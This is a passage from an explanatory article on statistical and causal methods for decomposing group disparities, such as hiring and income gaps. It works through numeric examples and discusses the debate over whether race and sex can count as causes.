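+ E[δ | B] · (E[T | A] − E[T | B])
+ E[T | A] · (E[δ | A] − E[δ | B])
+ Cov(T, δ | A) − Cov(T, δ | B)

Yu and Elwert call the four lines baseline, prevalence, effect and selection. They also connect the last three to a sequence of interventions:

| Stage | Gap in the hiring example | Component removed |
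|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 24 | |
| Lottery for qualifications within each group | 26.4 | Selection, −2.4 |
| B gets A's share of qualified applicants | 20.8 | Prevalence, 5.6 |
| Nobody is highly qualified | 22 | Effect, −1.2 |

The remaining 22 points are the baseline. Without the lottery, qualifications go to the people who gain most from them more consistently in B than in A. The lottery removes this advantage for B, which widens the gap.

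In the Jackson and VanderWeele approach, a single lottery gives B's applicants A's share of qualifications. This changes the gap by 5.6 − 4.8 = 0.8 points, because the lottery's effect combines prevalence with selection inside B. Yu and Elwert see this as a flaw, and it is one if the aim is to isolate prevalence, but 0.8 is still the right prediction for that lottery.

Their split also involves arbitrary choices. We could have used A's average effect in the prevalence line, a choice like that of a reference mapping. If we count low qualification as the treatment instead, the baseline becomes 20 points and the effect component becomes 0.8, while prevalence and selection stay the same.

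Yu and Elwert applied the split to 2,008 Americans who were aged 14 to 17 in 1979 and later finished high school. They compared those whose parents were in the top 40% by income with those whose parents were in the bottom 40%. The treatment is graduating from college by age 29, and the outcome is the person's own income rank between ages 35 and 44. People from richer families ranked 21 percentiles higher on average. About 34% of them had graduated from college by age 29, compared with 9% of those from poorer families.

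| Component | Neural networks | Conventional regression models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| Prevalence | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Effect | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Selection | −1.7 | −0.6 |

Nearly 90% of the gap would remain if nobody graduated from college. The difference in graduation rates accounts for about 15% of the gap. An unrecorded confounder would have to be about three times as strong as educational expectations, an especially strong confounder in the data, to reduce that 15% estimate to zero.

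The selection component is the new finding, and the evidence for it is weaker. It is statistically significant with three machine-learning methods but not with conventional models. Yu and Elwert suggest that poorer students choose college for its financial return, while richer students follow a social norm, but their estimates for poorer students alone are all close to zero and within sampling error of it. With neural networks, most of the component comes from richer students, among whom graduates seem to gain less from college than others would have. The practical difference from the Jackson and VanderWeele approach is also small here, since that approach would reduce the gap by 2.9 percentiles, compared with 3.1 for prevalence.

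A policymaker might want to equalize graduation rates only among students with the same academic record. Yu and Elwert compared people with the same test score and found that differences in graduation rates account for 3% to 6% of the gap.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

All of these studies treat group as a description, but some research on algorithmic decisions treats it as a cause. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, start with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may affect the second. They then split a disparity according to the paths that connect group and outcome.

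To see how this relates to the two-part split, add one variable to the hiring example: whether an applicant grew up in a city. City childhoods are more common in A for historical reasons, and they affect hiring only by making it easier to become highly qualified. The graph then has three paths:

- direct: group → hiring
- indirect: group → qualification → hiring
- spurious: group ↔ city childhood → qualification → hiring

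The double arrow means that group and city childhood are associated, but group didn't cause where someone grew up. "Spurious" is the standard term for an association that doesn't come from one variable affecting the other.

Write w for qualification and z for city childhood. If no unrecorded confounders affect these relationships, and A's mapping is the reference, the formulas are

direct = Σ p_B(w, z) · [m_A(w, z) − m_B(w, z)]
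indirect = Σ p_B(z) · [p_A(w | z) − p_B(w | z)] · m_A(w, z)
spurious = Σ [p_A(z) − p_B(z)] · p_A(w | z) · m_A(w, z)

The direct effect is exactly the mapping part, and the other two add up to the features part. Suppose the shares are:

| | Grew up in a city | Highly qualified, city | Highly qualified, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 30% |

These give the same 60% and 40% highly qualified as before. If B's applicants kept their own childhoods but had A's chances of becoming qualified, 50% of them would be highly qualified, 10 points more than now. At A's hiring rates, those 10 points would add 0.10 × 40 = 4 points to the share hired, which is the indirect effect. A's more urban childhoods account for the other 10 points of the difference in qualifications, so the spurious effect is also 4 points. The direct effect is 16 points.

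The two approaches give different results when the file is incomplete. The ordinary mapping part is 20 points, the sum of the direct and indirect effects, if the file records city childhood but not qualification, and 16 if it records qualification but not city childhood. Each figure is a correct answer to a different causal question, and we can use the graph to tell which question that is.

An unrecorded confounder is a bigger problem. Suppose motivation helps people both to become qualified and to get hired, and it is equally common in A and B. If becoming qualified is harder for B's members, its qualified members will tend to be more motivated than A's. Adding qualification to the file then means comparing equally qualified people who differ in motivation, so the mapping part understates the direct effect.

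Zhang and Bareinboim give a hiring example in which the whole disparity is spurious. A company hires only people with more education, and education makes people less religious, so it hires fewer believers. Religion has no effect on hiring, so measures that capture only its causal effects don't detect the disparity. They also simulate a population in which direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each nearly cancel, leaving a gap of less than one point.

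Zhang and Bareinboim nevertheless count spurious paths as a possible kind of discrimination. That description would fit the city childhoods if city landlords had refused tenants from B.

### What a cut-off adds

Decisions based on predictions can produce a larger disparity than the disparity in the data. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) give a simple case in *Mind the Gap*. An employer used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model that uses only the applicant's sex predicts a 49% chance of being hired for each woman and 51% for each man. If the employer now hires everyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%, it hires every man and no woman. The gap grows from 2 to 100 percentage points, although the predictions are accurate.

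To separate the two sources, they write each decision as the score plus whatever the cut-off adds or takes away:

decision = score + (decision − score)

Averaging the scores and the adjustments by group splits the gap in decisions into a gap in scores and a gap in adjustments. If the predictions are the best possible and there are no unrecorded confounders, the gap in scores matches the gap in the original outcomes along each causal path. The rest of the gap in decisions comes from the cut-off.

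In the running example, a model that uses group and qualification predicts the four actual hiring rates:

| Decision rule | Direct | Indirect and spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hiring rates | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Hire if the predicted chance is at least 50% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Hire if the predicted chance is at least 65% | 40 | 20 | 60 |

At 50%, the employer hires all the highly qualified applicants and no one else. The gap hardly changes, but the direct effect disappears and the effect of qualifications more than doubles. At 65%, the employer hires only highly qualified applicants from A, because those from B have a predicted chance of 60%.

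In data on defendants in Florida, Plecko and Bareinboim find no significant direct effect of race on reoffending, but a significant direct effect on a company's predictions of reoffending. They propose that regulators distinguish two permissions for an employer with a legitimate reason to use a feature. The employer could be allowed only to pass on the disparity the feature already produces, or also to let the cut-off enlarge it.

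### Is group membership a cause?

The direct effect compares someone's outcome with what it would have been in the other group. Many statisticians doubt that this comparison has a clear meaning for race or sex. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that there is "no causation without manipulation", and that attributes that nobody could change are not causes in this sense.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin addressed the problem in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) by treating perceived race as the cause. An experimenter can't change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it, as résumé audits do. The potential outcomes are the employer's responses to the same application under two perceived races. The treatment happens when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, so everything earlier, including schooling, is a background characteristic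 that the comparison may hold fixed.

This gives audit experiments a clear but narrow causal interpretation. It excludes any effect of race on the applicant's schooling and covers only decision-makers who perceive race.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the whole approach in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). She argues that it treats race like a drug that a researcher can give or withhold while everything else about the person stays the same. In her view, race is a social category that consists partly of people's place in society and the meanings others attach to them. Someone who asks for "the same person, but white" has already assumed that these things are separate from race.

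Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). An arrow from sex to another feature implies that the two are separate and that sex causes the other. The graph also assumes modularity, meaning that we can change one connection without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social status. The relationship is then constitutive, as when having three sides makes a shape a triangle without causing it to be one. In a later paper, *What Is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu argues that we need a theory of what race is to decide whether using a factor correlated with race amounts to using race.

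The objection matters because the two-part split requires a list of features distinct from group. If an applicant led a Black students' association, should the equally qualified white applicant have no such experience, lead a chess club, or lead an association for white students? An employer would read each of these differently. Similarly, an employer might reject people with a hairstyle worn mostly by members of B. If hairstyle is a feature, the resulting gap belongs to the features part, but if it is part of what membership of B means socially, we can't hold it fixed while changing group, and rejecting people for it looks like direct discrimination.

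The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replied in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2022) that most experiments on discrimination change a signal of race, not race itself. When researchers put different names on the same résumés, employers called back fewer applicants with some names than with others, and that is true on any theory of race. His reply defends this result but doesn't explain why it is racial discrimination rather than, say, a preference for certain names or for the social class they suggest. To explain that, we need to know what the names mean to employers, which is part of what Kohler-Hausmann and Hu were asking for.

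Jackson and VanderWeele instead avoid the question of whether race is a cause. They say that they don't mean to advance that debate, since their method estimates only the effects of features that someone could change. Their results apply to any definition of race that an investigator uses to form the groups. Yu and Elwert likewise note that an imagined intervention on race or gender may not be well defined, and they make causal assumptions only about the treatment. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) presents a method for choosing policies to reduce a disparity, which is meant to work with several views of what social categories are.

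This second reply works for questions about changing a feature. We can ask, without imagining anyone in a different group, how much an income gap would narrow if more people graduated from college. But such studies don't estimate direct discrimination, which most people who split a pay gap want to know about. For estimates of direct discrimination, the objection is most serious when an analyst uses observational data and holds features such as dialect, neighbourhood or hairstyle fixed. It is much weaker for a feature such as years of experience, which most people would recognize as the same thing in a man or a woman.
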